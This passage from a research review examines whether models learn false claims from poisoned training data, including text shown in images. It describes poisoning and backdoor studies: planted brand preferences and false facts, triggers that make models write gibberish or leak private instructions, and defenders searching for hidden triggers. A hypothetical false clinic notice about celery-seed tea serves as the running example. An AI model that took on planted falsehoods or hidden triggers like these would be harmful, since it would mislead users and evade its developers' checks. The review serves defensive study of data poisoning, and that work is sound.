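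Jian and Yang also report that the effect persisted through five passes of training. However, the poisoned examples stayed in the training set throughout, so this doesn't show that the false answers would survive later training on clean data. CleanCLIP is a better test of that, although on a different kind of model.

They also tried several defences. Randomly resizing or cropping the poisoned pictures often made the attacker need more of them, but the Trump attack still reached about 90% with a poison rate of 3%. JPEG compression, which discards fine detail, largely stopped the car attack but not the other two. Filters for unusual pictures did little better than chance, and the best one caught about 13% of the poisoned pictures when it flagged the most suspicious 10% of the data.

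None of these defences is suited to a false sentence that is plainly readable in an image. The clinic notice would remain legible after moderate compression or resizing, and a filter for unusual pictures would be unlikely to flag it among thousands of other notices. These experiments also do not establish whether a model trained on the notice could repeat its claim without being shown a picture.

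## Facts shown only in pictures: what models can later say in words

Several experiments have tested whether models can say in words what they learned from pictures. The models could state much of what they had learned in some experiments and almost none of it in others. The most likely reason is that some models had to produce text during training and others had to produce pictures.

### Models that learn to draw the answer

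A unified multimodal model can both write text and generate images, so its developer can put a fact in a picture the model learns to draw and leave it out of the prompt. Li, Hong and colleagues (2026) used this idea to build a test called Knowledge Transfer Probing in *Can Visual Generation Expand What Unified Multimodal Models Know?* In one training example, the prompt asks for a picture of Arvenbrock's jersey, and the target picture shows the number 10. After training, the researchers ask the model for Arvenbrock's number in text, without a picture.

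Arvenbrock is fictional, so the model can't have learned the number anywhere else. The team invented 350 such facts, 50 in each of seven categories, and made about 25 pictures of each in different scenes. They used a language model to check that the captions didn't reveal the answers. They then trained three models (BAGEL, SenseNova-U1 and GLM-Omni), adding 10,000 unrelated typed questions to teach the answer format.

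The researchers tested whether the model could draw each fact correctly and whether it could state it in text. Each cell below gives the drawing score first, then the text score.

| Fact shown in the picture | Guessing | BAGEL | GLM-Omni | SenseNova-U1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour of a font | 16.7% | 20% / 14% | 70% / 16% | 32% / 20% |
| Number of objects in a collection | 25% | 42% / 14% | 46% / 24% | 34% / 32% |
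| Shape of a badge | 20% | 58% / 10% | 88% / 20% | 98% / 20% |
| Larger of two countries on a map | 50% | 60% / 24% | 24% / 40% | 98% / 68% |
| Arrangement of stripes on a flag | About 0% | 0% / 0% | 62% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| Number on a jersey | About 0% | 4% / 0% | 72% / 2% | 88% / 0% |
| Title of a book | About 0% | 36% / 0% | 16% / 0% | 78% / 0% |

Book titles are the closest match to a false sentence in a screenshot. The models drew the right title in 16% to 78% of cases, but none could state any title in text.

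The scoring exaggerates this gap. A drawn title counted as correct with up to three wrong letters, depending on its length, while a typed answer had to match except for capitals and punctuation. Jersey numbers are a fairer comparison because the digits had to be exactly right in both tests. SenseNova-U1 drew 44 of the 50 numbers correctly and stated none of them.

Li and colleagues conclude that some knowledge passes directly from pictures to language, but their evidence is weak. The only text score clearly above guessing is SenseNova-U1's 34 out of 50 on the sizes of countries. A model that guessed would score that high less than 1% of the time in a single category. But the table has twelve comparisons in which guessing had a real chance of success, so the probability of at least one such score from guessing alone is about 9%.

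### Practice at connecting pictures and words

To help the models, the researchers then split the entities in each category in half and added ten typed questions and answers about each entity in the first half. For the second half, the answers still appeared only in pictures. If the typed examples taught a general skill of putting facts learned from pictures into words, scores on the second half should rise.

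In another version, they added mixed examples for the first half, in which the model generates a picture, describes it and then answers. They tested the resulting models in text alone, and again with the option to generate a picture before answering.

| Training and test | BAGEL | GLM-Omni | SenseNova-U1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures only | 8.9% | 14.6% | 20.0% |
| Typed questions added | 15.4% | 12.6% | 28.0% |
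| Mixed examples also added | 17.1% | 26.9% | 28.6% |
| Same as above, but the model draws before answering | 20.6% | 41.1% | 34.9% |
| Book titles alone, in all four cases | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The first four rows are averages over the seven categories. The pictures-only scores cover all 50 entities in each category, while the others cover only the 25 without typed answers, so small differences from the first row mean little.

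The large gains came in a few categories. With the mixed examples, SenseNova-U1's score on badge shapes rose from 20% to 84%, and GLM-Omni's score on flag stripes rose from 0% to 40%. Training the models to draw was part of the reason. When the researchers kept the mixed examples but stopped training GLM-Omni on the pictures in them, its average score fell from 26.9% to 13.7%.

After this training, the models still got 0% of the jersey numbers right in the text-only test. When they drew the jersey first, they got 4%, 36% and 20% right. The information was evidently in their weights, and they could retrieve some of it by drawing the jersey and reading the number.

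Even drawing first didn't help with book titles. The models could learn titles from text, since they answered 76% to 96% of title questions correctly for entities with typed answers. The paper doesn't explain why they scored zero for the rest. One possible reason is that a weak association is enough to pick one badge shape out of five, but a title requires every word. A model that draws first must also draw the title without a mistake and read it back exactly.

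### Modal aphasia

A similar gap exists in a commercial product, ChatGPT-5. In *Modal Aphasia*, Aerni, Swanson and colleagues (2025) asked it to draw nine well-known film posters from memory and, in separate conversations, to describe them. Another AI model wrote a checklist of details for each poster and marked the drawings and descriptions against it, and the researchers then checked the results by hand. The drawings failed about 6% of the checks and the descriptions 45%. One description wrongly gave Harry Potter a wand instead of a sword.

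The checklists included each poster's title but none of its other text, so the test mostly covers people and objects. OpenAI hasn't published GPT-5's training data. Aerni and colleagues suggest that websites more often show a poster beside the film's title than describe it in words, which would give the model few written descriptions to learn from.

To control the training, they taught two smaller open models, Janus-Pro and Harmon, to draw 600 invented people from their names. They updated only the language-model part of each, so the new knowledge had to go into the same weights that produce text. Both models drew the faces accurately, but on multiple-choice questions about the same people's eyes, hair and accessories, the models scored barely above the 20% or so expected from guessing.

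Aerni and colleagues also ruled out simple copying of training pictures. They taught the models made-up words for shapes, colours, patterns and positions, then asked for pictures of combinations that hadn't appeared in training. Janus-Pro put the shape in the right place in about 97% of its pictures, but when asked which position a word referred to, it scored below the 25% expected from guessing.

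Training can leave a trace of a fact even when the model can't state it. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026) describes models trained on computer-generated scenes of simple objects. The researchers removed a concept such as "yellow" from the captions and questions but kept it in the drawing examples. The models then failed questions about yellow objects, even when shown the picture. But after further training that included such questions, they learned the colour faster than models that had never drawn it. Their average accuracy during this training was 13 to 27 percentage points higher for the colours and shapes tested. A model that can draw a false claim but not state it might therefore learn to state it more easily later.

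### Models that learn to write the answer

Training a model to write its answer gives a different result. Wen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Cross-Modality Memorization in Vision-Language Models*, invented 100 people, each with a name, an appearance and 100 slightly different portraits. They also produced 100 typed descriptions of each person, in the style of someone describing a friend.

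The researchers used Gemma 3, a family of open vision-language models from Google. One copy learned to name people from portraits, and another learned to name them from written descriptions. They then tested both copies on new portraits and new descriptions of the same people. The figures below come from a part of the study in which the models also learned a second task.

| Trained to name people from | Correct on new portraits | Correct on new descriptions |
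|---|---|---|
| Portraits | 100% | 62–68% |
| Descriptions | 35–36% | 100% |

Random guessing among 100 names would be right about 1% of the time. The model trained on portraits could therefore use much of what it had learned when given only text. Transfer in the other direction was weaker.

Larger models didn't close the gap. Wen and colleagues trained versions with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters, and the larger ones named more people correctly from both portraits and descriptions. But the relation between the two scores hardly changed, so a larger model that matched a smaller one on portraits would also score about the same on descriptions.

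Variety in the portraits had a similar effect. When training used the same portrait of each person in every pass, the model's accuracy began to fall after 25 passes. With a new portrait in each pass, accuracy kept rising, although the relation between the two scores again stayed about the same. Copies of a viral screenshot are more like the repeated portrait. Adding captioned pictures of similar invented people did improve transfer, but adding captioned photographs from an ordinary public dataset didn't.

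The good transfer may partly reflect the choice of model. *Too Late to Recall* (Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues, 2025) compared how well 14 vision-language models recalled facts about a thing when shown its picture and when given its name in text. Eleven did worse with pictures, even counting only those they had identified correctly. The two Gemma 3 models did no worse with pictures. Several of the weaker models identified the object too late in their processing to use the layers that normally retrieve facts. Repeating the portrait experiment on one of those might show less transfer.

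In *BLEnD-Vis*, Tan, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained four models on multiple-choice questions about which region a food or custom comes from. Training on typed questions raised scores on picture questions by 16 percentage points on average, while training on picture questions raised scores on typed questions by only 4. This seems to contradict the finding that pictures transfer better to text than text does to pictures, but the facts in the test were kept out of the training set. The models were therefore learning how to handle this kind of question, whereas those of Wen and colleagues were learning particular facts.

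### Why the objective matters

The experiments by Li and colleagues and by Wen and colleagues switched between pictures and words at different points. In the portrait experiment, the question changed from a portrait to a description, while the answer was always a typed name. Knowledge Transfer Probing always used typed questions, but the model had to write an answer it had previously drawn.

This difference affects what the training rewards. In the portrait experiment, every training step made the model more likely to output the typed name. In Knowledge Transfer Probing, each step on a jersey picture improved the drawing, and nothing rewarded the model for writing "10". The training objective could plausibly explain the conflicting results, but this is an inference, because the studies also used different models and different kinds of fact, and neither varied the objective alone.

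A model that has learned to write two facts about a picture may still struggle to recall one from the other. Wen and colleagues also gave each invented person a three-digit favourite number. They trained a model to write both the name and the number when shown a portrait, which it did perfectly. It produced the right number 50% of the time from a typed description, but 7% of the time from the person's name alone.

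A model trained on the clinic notice could have the same problem. It might complete the false sentence when given a typed description of the leaflet but answer correctly when a patient asks about the tea. A study that used only one kind of question could therefore miss what the model had learned.

### Correcting the fact in the wrong form

If a model learns a falsehood from pictures, the easiest remedy is to train it further on typed corrections. Wen and colleagues tested something similar by retraining their models with a new name for each person and measuring how much the old names persisted.

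One model had learned the names from portraits. After the researchers retrained it on descriptions, it mostly stopped giving the old names for descriptions but still usually gave them for portraits. When they retrained it on portraits instead, its use of the old names fell about equally in both tests. Models that had learned from descriptions also kept much of their original knowledge on typed questions after retraining on portraits.

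A developer who used typed corrections might therefore see a model pass a text-only test on celery-seed tea and assume the problem was gone, even though the model could still repeat the claim when somebody uploaded a similar notice.

Aerni and colleagues found a comparable weakness in safety training. They used pictures of feet as a harmless stand-in for forbidden content. They taught Janus-Pro to draw these pictures in response to a rare phrase, then trained it, in text, to refuse requests for them. It refused 89% of requests that used ordinary words but only 24% of those that used the rare phrase.

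### Text that the training task ignores

The clinic notice might also appear in a training picture without being part of the task. For example, it could hang on the wall behind a doctor in a photograph, while the training question is about the doctor's coat. Vision-language training normally scores only the text the model writes, not the picture it receives, so this example would not directly teach the model what the notice says.

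Wen and colleagues printed each invented person's favourite number on that person's portraits and trained the model only to give the name. When they later tried to get the model to state the numbers, the success rate was near zero.

They then looked for subtler traces with a membership inference test, which checks whether a model reacts differently to something that was in its training data. They put either the person's own number or somebody else's on a new portrait and compared how well the model predicted the name. A score of 50% means the two cases are indistinguishable, and 100% means they can always be told apart. The score rose to about 70% after 100 training passes.

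Wen and colleagues interpret this as unintentional memorisation and advise developers to filter or redact private details in training pictures. But the model may have learned only to get from the number to the name, and not the reverse, because each number belonged to one person and was therefore a useful clue to the name. The failed attempts to extract the numbers fit this explanation. A notice on a doctor's wall gives no clue to the colour of the doctor's coat, so the model would probably be even less likely to learn its wording.

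### Masked text in page images

Training on documents is different because the words on the page are often exactly what the model must produce. In *MiniCPM-V 4.5*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025) say that software for extracting text from PDFs often fails on complicated layouts. They instead train their open vision-language model, which has 8 billion parameters, on images of pages and use the document's original text as the correct answer.

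For each page, the training software damages some regions of text to varying degrees. The model must then write the original words.

- **Light damage:** The words are still legible, so the model can read them.
- **Heavy noise:** Single letters are unreliable, so the model has to combine what it can see with the rest of the page and what it already knows.
- **A complete mask:** No trace of the words remains. The model can use only the surrounding text, pictures and tables, along with its stored knowledge.

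Suppose a leaflet contains the clinic notice and the mask covers "blood-pressure tablets". The model receives "Celery-seed tea replaces" followed by a blank, and the training software adjusts the model to make the missing words more likely. If the rest of the leaflet doesn't reveal those words, the model can get better at this example only by storing something about the claim.

The standard loss for a word is −log p, where p is the probability that the model gave it. Lowering this loss raises the word's score in proportion to 1 − p. A model can copy a legible word, so it might give that word a probability of 0.99, but it has to get a masked word from another source and might give it a probability of only 0.001. With these invented probabilities, the increase in score is proportional to 0.01 for the legible word and 0.999 for the masked word, which is about 100 times as large.

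Pinto, Rauschmayr and colleagues (2024) provide some experimental support for this reasoning in *Extracting Training Data from Document-Based VQA Models*. They trained three older models to answer questions about scanned documents, then blanked out the answers on the training pages and asked the same questions again. To exclude answers that a model could work out from the rest of the page, they compared each model with a copy that hadn't been trained on those examples.

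A model called Donut memorised 63 of 4,654 test answers when trained on high-resolution pages and 756 when trained at the lowest resolution. Pinto and colleagues suggest that a model memorises more when the words are hard to read, because it then has no easier way to produce the right answer. Some of the memorised answers were personal details that appeared only once in the training set. PaLI-3, which had the broadest pretraining of their three models, memorised few answers when trained at high resolution.

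These tests don't show that the model could have answered from text alone, because it still saw the rest of the page. But the researchers found that giving the model the exact training question mattered more for extracting an answer than giving it other parts of the page.

Models therefore seem more likely to store knowledge from pictures through masked-page training than through learning to draw. This is an inference, because Yu and colleagues don't report a text-only recall test. They trained one version of their model with the masking task and another on text from an external extraction program. The masked version scored higher on MMMU, a set of university-level questions with pictures (51.4 against 49.0), and on a test of reading text in images (617 against 576). Either gain could come from better reading or reasoning rather than from remembered documents.

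The effect may also be weaker than the example suggests. A model may see a given page only once, with a different part masked, and learn from thousands of other pages that "replaces" tends to precede certain kinds of word. It would then get better at guessing plausible text without learning this claim. Yu and colleagues also keep the language-model part frozen in the first two of their three pretraining stages, so a page could change those weights only in the third stage or later. Masked-page training therefore gives a model fewer chances to learn a false claim than transcribing the page into a text corpus does.

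### The experiment nobody seems to have done

None of these studies trained models on pictures containing false sentences and then tested them on those sentences in text alone, with a separate comparison for each training objective. A brief literature search in October 2026 found no published test of this kind, although one may exist. Knowledge Transfer Probing comes closest, but it covers only models that learn to draw the text.

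A suitable experiment could use 300 invented claims and divide them among six conditions:

| What the model receives in training | What it learns to produce |
|---|---|
| The start of the claim as typed text | The rest of the claim |
| A legible picture of the claim | A transcription |
| A picture with part of the claim masked | The masked words |
| A prompt that doesn't contain the claim | A picture that shows it |
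| A legible picture of the claim | The answer to an unrelated question, such as the colour of the paper |
| Nothing about the claim | Nothing about the claim |

The researchers would train six copies of a unified model and rotate the claims, so that each claim appeared under a different condition in each copy. Some claims are easier to learn or guess than others, and the rotation would keep this from favouring one condition. Each condition would have 50 claims per copy, giving 300 results. If a condition scored zero out of 300, its true success rate would probably be below about 1%. With a score of zero out of 50, as in Knowledge Transfer Probing, the true rate could still be nearly 6%.

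Each claim would need to appear the same number of times in every condition that includes it, and captions and file names could not hint at it. The researchers could also pair half of the claims with typed statements that contradict them, because a claim like the one about celery-seed tea would face such contradictions in practice.

After training, the researchers would ask about each claim in text, with several wordings and starting points. For the tea, they might ask whether it can replace the tablets, and separately what a patient could take instead of the tablets. They would count an answer as a failure only if it adopts the claim. They should also show the model the training pictures with the claim blanked out, as Pinto and colleagues did. If the model could complete the picture but not answer the typed question, it would have stored the claim in a form that text-only tests miss.

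The results would help developers decide which pictures to check. If models learned claims from transcription and masked pages but not from the unrelated questions, developers could focus on documents whose text the model is trained to produce. If models also learned from the unrelated questions, any legible false claim in a training picture would matter, even one in the background of a photograph.

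A small version of the test shouldn't need much computing power, since Wen and colleagues ran all their training on a single graphics processor. But it would cover only fine-tuning, and a model might learn the claims differently if they appeared in its pretraining data.

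## Whether a learned falsehood lasts: the bushfire posts and related experiments

A model that has learned a falsehood may lose it as training continues. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, studied this with real Facebook posts about Australia's 2019–20 bushfires and with invented claims about capital cities. They used the posts as text, so their results apply to an image containing false text only after a person or software has transcribed the words.

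### What the models wrote about the fires

In January 2020, Facebook posts falsely claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. According to the police update for the same period, officers had taken legal action against 183 people, some of whom only got a caution, and had charged 24 people over fires allegedly lit on purpose.

Tian and Rizoiu continued pretraining a small language model on 256,000 tokens of text. One version of the text included 100 passages based on the misleading posts, and these passages made up 1.76% of the tokens. A second version had corrected passages in the same places, and a third had neutral background text. They trained three models on each version. The paper's main text names the model as Qwen3.5, but its more detailed appendix gives Qwen2.5-1.5B, an older model with 1.5 billion parameters.

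Each model then answered 12 prompts about the fires, such as requests for a summary, an opinion or a public briefing. Two people labelled the answers without knowing which text each model had learned from.

| Passages in the training text | Answers asserting arson arrests | Answers with a wrong number of people charged |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading | 15 of 36 | 17 of 36 |
| Corrected | 3 of 36 | 18 of 36 |
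| Neutral | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |

The three models trained on the misleading posts made the false claim in 5, 2 and 8 of their 12 answers each, while no control model made it more than once. Thirteen of those 15 answers were to prompts that never mentioned arson. When asked for a public briefing, the trained models made the claim in seven of nine answers. The difference between the trained and control models is clear, but the exact rate is uncertain because the result comes from one set of posts and three training runs.

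Only seven of the 15 assertions included the number 183. Others put the number of people police had arrested for arson at 13, 18 or 133. A search for "183" would therefore miss more than half of the false answers. The fake clinic notice about celery-seed tea could cause the same problem. A model's answers might no longer include the detail that the tea works "after ten days" but still include the claim that it replaces the tablets.

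Models trained on the corrected posts usually wrote about charges instead of arrests, but they got the number of people charged wrong about as often as the models trained on the false posts did. One model wrote that police had charged 14 people. Models this small seem to learn numbers poorly from so little training, whether the numbers are true or false.

### Separating the number from the wording

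The posts contained two errors, so Tian and Rizoiu wrote new passages that varied the number and the wording separately. Each passage gave the number as 24 or 183 and described either charges over alleged deliberate fires or arrests for arson. They again trained three models on each version and asked each model four questions written before training.

| Passages in the training text | Answers asserting arson arrests | Answers giving 183 |
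|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| 24 charges | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| 24 arson arrests | 7 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| 183 charges | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 183 arson arrests | 8 of 12 | 5 of 12 |

The models learned the two errors largely independently. Models trained on the arrest wording made false claims about arrests even when that wording appeared with the correct number. They never mentioned charges, the true account, whereas models trained on the wording about charges did so in at least half of their answers. On the 12 earlier prompts, only the versions with the arrest wording led models to repeat the arrest claim, in 14 or 15 of 36 answers for the number 24 and 16 of 36 for 183.

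A fact-checker who corrected only the number in a viral post would therefore leave the more damaging error in place, as would a developer who filtered training text for a known false figure.

### The number faded during training

In a separate test, the researchers asked the models trained on the misleading posts how many people police had charged over deliberately lit fires. A quarter of the way through training, 22 of 48 replies gave the figure as 183. By the end, only three did. But 15 of the 22 had changed to 133, and no model gave the correct answer of 24.

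To see whether this would affect a decision, they applied a rule to each reply. Under the rule, an official orders an inquiry if police have charged more people than a threshold, set at either 50 or 100. The true figure is below both thresholds, while 133 and 183 are above both. The replies led to the wrong decision in 78 of 96 cases early on and 86 of 96 at the end, even though the number from the posts had nearly disappeared by then.

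The posts were only part of the reason for these errors. Wrong decisions also rose after neutral training, from 55 to 68 of 96, often because the model gave the figure 133. All three versions of the text contained accurate passages about the 183 people who faced some kind of legal action, which may have made large numbers more likely. The corrected posts led to 48 wrong decisions.

Tian and Rizoiu conclude that the misleading story lasts longer than the number. Their evidence is incomplete because they report the arrest claims at only one point in training. The story was still present then, but it might have been fading too. The number faded within a single training run, with no separate stage of clean training. They compare this fading with *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2024), in which facts inserted during pretraining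 also faded as training went on.

### The capitals game

In a more controlled test, Tian and Rizoiu taught models false capitals, such as Berlin for France. They added 1,000 false statements about each chosen country to training text that also contained true ones. The dose was very high, with false statements making up about 35% of the tokens in the runs with the smallest models. Matched models received true statements instead of the added false ones.

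The direct test compared the probabilities each model assigned to the true and false capitals as the next words of a sentence. The researchers also used the models' answers to play a guessing game that never appeared in training. Each of eight cards shows a city and has a seven-digit code made up of 0s and 1s. For each digit, the researchers ask the model a question such as "Is the capital of France one of these four cities?", listing the cities whose cards have a 1 in that position. A fixed rule then picks the card whose code is closest to the model's seven answers.

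For example, Paris might have the code 1010101 and Berlin 0110011, which differ in the first, second, fifth and sixth digits. If the model has learned that Paris is the capital but gets one question wrong, its answers are one digit away from Paris and at least three from every other card, so the rule still picks Paris. Berlin wins over Paris only if the model's answers match Berlin's code on at least three of the four questions that separate them, or on two if the tie-break goes to Berlin.

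The false capital nearly always won the direct test, but the rule picked it far less often in the game:

| Model | False capital preferred directly | False card picked (clean → poisoned model) | True card picked (clean → poisoned model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 100% | 6.9% → 21.3% | 56.5% → 34.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100% | 1.6% → 5.6% | 88.7% → 85.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.4% | 1.1% → 2.8% | 95.8% → 88.4% |
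| Gemma-2-9B | 98.6% | 3.1% → 13.4% | 88.1% → 61.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6% | 0.3% → 2.7% | 99.4% → 96.1% |

One likely reason is that the direct test resembles the training sentences, while the game uses a different kind of question. The models had also been trained on hundreds of true statements about each capital. They may have kept both the true and the false claim and used different ones for different questions.

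A direct question can also fail to reveal a falsehood. When the researchers asked one poisoned model for the currency of Chile, it answered correctly. When they told it to name the capital first, it named Berlin and then gave the euro as the currency. Only four prompts passed all the checks needed for a fair comparison, so the result shows that the error can happen but not how common it is.

### Further training without the falsehoods

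Tian and Rizoiu tried two ways of repairing the poisoned models. The first, which they call background replay, was to continue training on text that didn't mention the affected countries. If the false capitals faded with time, this training should have weakened them.

Replay, which here meant further training on geography statements about other countries, did not reduce how often the models gave the false capital. Three Qwen2.5-1.5B models began their answers with it on 121 of 165 prompts before replay and on 146 after 2,048 further training updates, with an increase in every run. Practice on similar sentences may have made the models more likely to begin an answer with a city name, whether true or false.

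The falsehoods also survived in Llama and Gemma models. After training on fresh background text, the Llama model still stated 11 of 12 false capitals and the Gemma model stated all 12, though each was tested in only one run. The 2,048 updates on the Qwen models used only about 2 million tokens, so these results don't rule out slow fading over the billions of tokens in a developer's later training.

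### Training on the truth

The second repair was to train the poisoned models on true statements about the same countries. In the single runs with Llama and Gemma, the models then answered direct questions with all 12 correct capitals and didn't return to the false ones during a further 512,000 tokens of unrelated text.

The effect on the game depended on how the researchers had poisoned the model. In the replacement study, they replaced true statements in the training data with false ones. After correction, the poisoned models preferred the true capital in at least 96.4% of direct comparisons, but the rule picked the true card only 10.8% of the time. Random guessing would give 12.5%, and clean models that received the same correction scored 88.4%.

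The paper misleadingly describes this as restoring the fact but not the decisions built on it. Before correction, the game picked the true card for the poisoned models 81.1% to 93.5% of the time. The falsehoods had therefore done little harm to these decisions, and the attempted correction made them much worse.

The rule picked the false capitals on only 25 of 825 boards, so they weren't re-emerging either. The corrected models had become almost useless at the yes-or-no questions, answering "true" about half the time whether or not it was right. They were also bad at questions that listed the true and false capitals together, which a model could answer correctly whichever capital it treated as true.

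To check that the earlier poisoning mattered, the researchers compared correction with replay in both poisoned and clean models:

Δ = (poisoned, corrected − poisoned, replayed) − (clean, corrected − clean, replayed),

where each term is the percentage of games in which the rule picked the true card. The three runs gave −67.3, −27.3 and −72.4 percentage points, so correction did much more damage to models with a history of poisoning. This is good evidence for the three runs, but not for models in general. The team had screened nine combinations of model and type of fact, and this was the only one where the clean models stayed good at the game throughout.

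The effect was milder when the researchers added false statements without removing the true ones. Correction raised the preference for the true capital to 98.8%, and success in the game fell only from 88.8% to 82.7%. Compared with clean models, the poisoned ones did worse in some runs and better in others. This setup is closer to the web, where the clinic notice would appear alongside accurate advice about blood-pressure tablets.

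Even here, correction didn't remove every effect of the falsehood. The corrected models scored the true capital above the false one by a margin of about 5, compared with 13 to 17 for clean models. When told to use the false capital, they did so on 125 of 165 boards, compared with 72 for clean models. The smaller margin might make the falsehood easier to bring back, but the researchers didn't test whether a few new false documents would bring it back.

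### Falsehoods planted in pretraining

Commercial models go through much more training after pretraining than these did. Graf and colleagues, whose estimates of how many planted comments reach a corpus appeared earlier, also tested what further training does to a planted preference. They pretrained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on web text that included claims such as "Citroën is better than Renault", then fine-tuned the models on ordinary conversations and safety examples, which contained none of the planted text.

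The researchers measured how often each model gave a higher probability to a statement favouring the promoted brand than to the same statement with the names swapped. A useful measure of persistence is the share of the effect that is left:

share left = (poisoned − clean, after fine-tuning) / (poisoned − clean, before fine-tuning).

These are the results when planted text made up 0.1% of the pretraining tokens. The last column is calculated from the other two.

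| Parameters | Effect before fine-tuning | Effect after fine-tuning | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +18.6 points | +7.4 points | 40% |
| 150 million | +20.1 | +5.6 | 28% |
| 260 million | +19.6 | +4.9 | 25% |
| 709 million | +20.7 | +0.9 | 4% |
| 1.3 billion | +19.0 | +2.6 | 14% |

The two largest models kept under 15% of the effect. Lower doses had a smaller initial effect on the 1.3-billion-parameter model, but slightly more of it remained. The model kept 18% when planted text made up 0.01% of the tokens, and 21% when it made up 0.001%. All these remaining effects are only 2 to 3 points, measured on three pairs of brands with 20 test questions each, so chance may account for part of them.

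The format of the planted text also mattered. The figures above are for text laid out as a conversation between a user and an assistant. When Graf and colleagues removed the labels and planted the same kind of claim as plain text, the planting worked almost as well before fine-tuning, but in the largest model the effect after it was −0.3 points. Text transcribed from a screenshot would more often resemble the plain version.

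In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) reached a more worrying conclusion. They pretrained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned. They then fine-tuned the models on example conversations and trained them on human preferences with DPO (described earlier). Three of their four attacks still had a measurable effect after this training.

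One of the three attacks planted beliefs without using a trigger. It targeted 50 product comparisons and 50 factual ones, and always promoted the wrong answer to the factual ones. The finished models favoured the planted answers more often than clean models did. In one example, the 7-billion-parameter model generated the false claim that Texas is smaller than California, supported by invented areas for both states.

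The other attacks used triggers. A trigger that made models write gibberish still worked for up to 100% of prompts, and it persisted even when poisoned text was only 0.001% of the tokens. Another, which made models repeat private instructions, also persisted. Only the trigger meant to make models answer harmful requests did not measurably persist. Safety training specifically teaches models to refuse such requests, which may be why it removed this behaviour but not the others.

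### How far the results conflict

The studies differ in several ways that affect how long a falsehood might last:

| Experiment | When the model read the false text | Parameters | False share of tokens | Later training | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tian and Rizoiu, bushfires | Continued pretraining | 1.5 billion | 1.76% | None | Claims in written answers |
| Tian and Rizoiu, capitals with truths kept | Continued pretraining | 1.5 billion | About 35% | About 2 million tokens of background text or corrections | Direct answers and a game |
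| Graf and colleagues | Pretraining | 65 million to 1.3 billion | 0.001% to 0.1% | Fine-tuning on conversations and safety examples | Preference between brands |
| Zhang and colleagues | Pretraining | 604 million to 7 billion | 0.1% | Fine-tuning, then DPO | Preference between products or facts |

The two pretraining studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because they apply different standards to the same kind of measurement. Zhang and colleagues call an attack persistent if it has any measurable effect after later training. By that standard, the 2.6 points left in Graf and colleagues' largest model might also count as persistent. Zhang and colleagues describe their models before fine-tuning only with examples, so readers can't calculate what share of the original effect remained.

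Model size doesn't explain the remaining difference, since the two studies tested overlapping ranges of sizes. The amount of planted text doesn't explain it either, since Zhang and colleagues emphasised persistence but used less text per claim. Graf and colleagues trained their largest model on about 52 million tokens of planted text about a single pair of brands. Zhang and colleagues used about 100 million tokens, or about 1 million for each of their 100 comparisons if they divided the tokens equally. The two teams used different data for later training, which could matter more, but nobody has compared the two sets of data directly.

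Graf and colleagues' results are harder to reconcile with the background replay. In both cases, the later training presumably contained little about the planted claim, yet the false capitals survived while most of the brand preference disappeared. The dose of false capitals was far higher, which may have made them harder to remove.

Another possibility is that fine-tuning hid the preference without erasing it. After fine-tuning, Graf and colleagues asked their test questions in a chat format, which the plain planted text didn't resemble. That mismatch could explain why claims planted as plain text lost the most. Giving the fine-tuned models plain text to complete would help settle the question. If the preference came back, fine-tuning would have changed only when the models express it.

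Brand preferences are also an imperfect substitute for false facts, because a question of preference has no correct answer that the model could have learned and that might outweigh the planted text. The factual comparisons by Zhang and colleagues are closer to the celery-seed claim. So is the medical study by Alber and colleagues described earlier, in which instruction tuning reportedly failed to remove the false content.

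### Overwriting a fact the model already knows

Updating a model with new documents might replace something true it has already learned. Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026), in *Layer of Truth*, tested this by continuing the pretraining of Qwen2.5 models with up to 7 billion parameters. They chose 52 well-known facts, such as that hockey players hit a puck, and wrote a plausible false version of each. The training text repeated the true and false versions in different proportions, in the styles of news reports, forum posts and other sources.

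| False versions in the training text | Test items on which the model gave the false answer |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90% or 100% | Over 55%, up to about 64% |

The paper's abstract gives "over 55%" for the whole range from 50% to 100%, but its results section doesn't support that figure at 50%. At that level, true and false versions were equally common, and the true answer usually kept its advantage, probably because the model had already learned it. An earlier workshop version of *Layer of Truth* claimed that facts flipped with "minimal poisoned exposure", which fits poorly with the low rates at 10%.

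The change was often sudden. A model could prefer the right answer for many checkpoints and then switch to the wrong one within a short stretch of training, so a developer who tested it only occasionally might see no warning.

Churina and colleagues also undid some of the changes. They ran a clean model and a poisoned model on the same question, then copied the clean model's internal activations at one layer into the poisoned model. This restored the preference for the true answer in up to 56.8% of cases, but it worked less well where the false preference was strong. The method helps locate the change inside the model, but it isn't a practical repair, because anyone with the clean model could use that instead.

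The experiment is better evidence of how models learn falsehoods than of how long they keep them. The training text contained only the tested facts, true or false, and the researchers didn't follow it with clean training. At high doses, the training also damaged the models more generally. Early in training they could write fluent explanations for false answers, but later their explanations became repetitive.

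### Finding a falsehood nobody suspects

Correction works only if the developer knows what to correct. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested whether a defender could find planted behaviour without access to the training data. They built about 800 poisoned models, ranging from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. The defender could inspect a model's weights and knew what kind of bad behaviour to look for, such as answering harmful requests.

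The most successful method added about 24,000 words and word fragments to test prompts, one at a time, and ranked them by how often they caused the bad behaviour. The true trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 tests, but the researchers had put it in the list themselves, so the tests don't show whether a defender would think of trying it. Three methods that used the model's gradients to search for a trigger never found one.

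The researchers trained one group of models to write negatively about Elon Musk whenever he came up, with no special trigger word. Hughes and colleagues say that a defender who doesn't already suspect the target can't find this behavior by searching through words. A false fact about blood-pressure tablets would be at least as hard to find, because it would affect only answers on that subject and might not change their tone.

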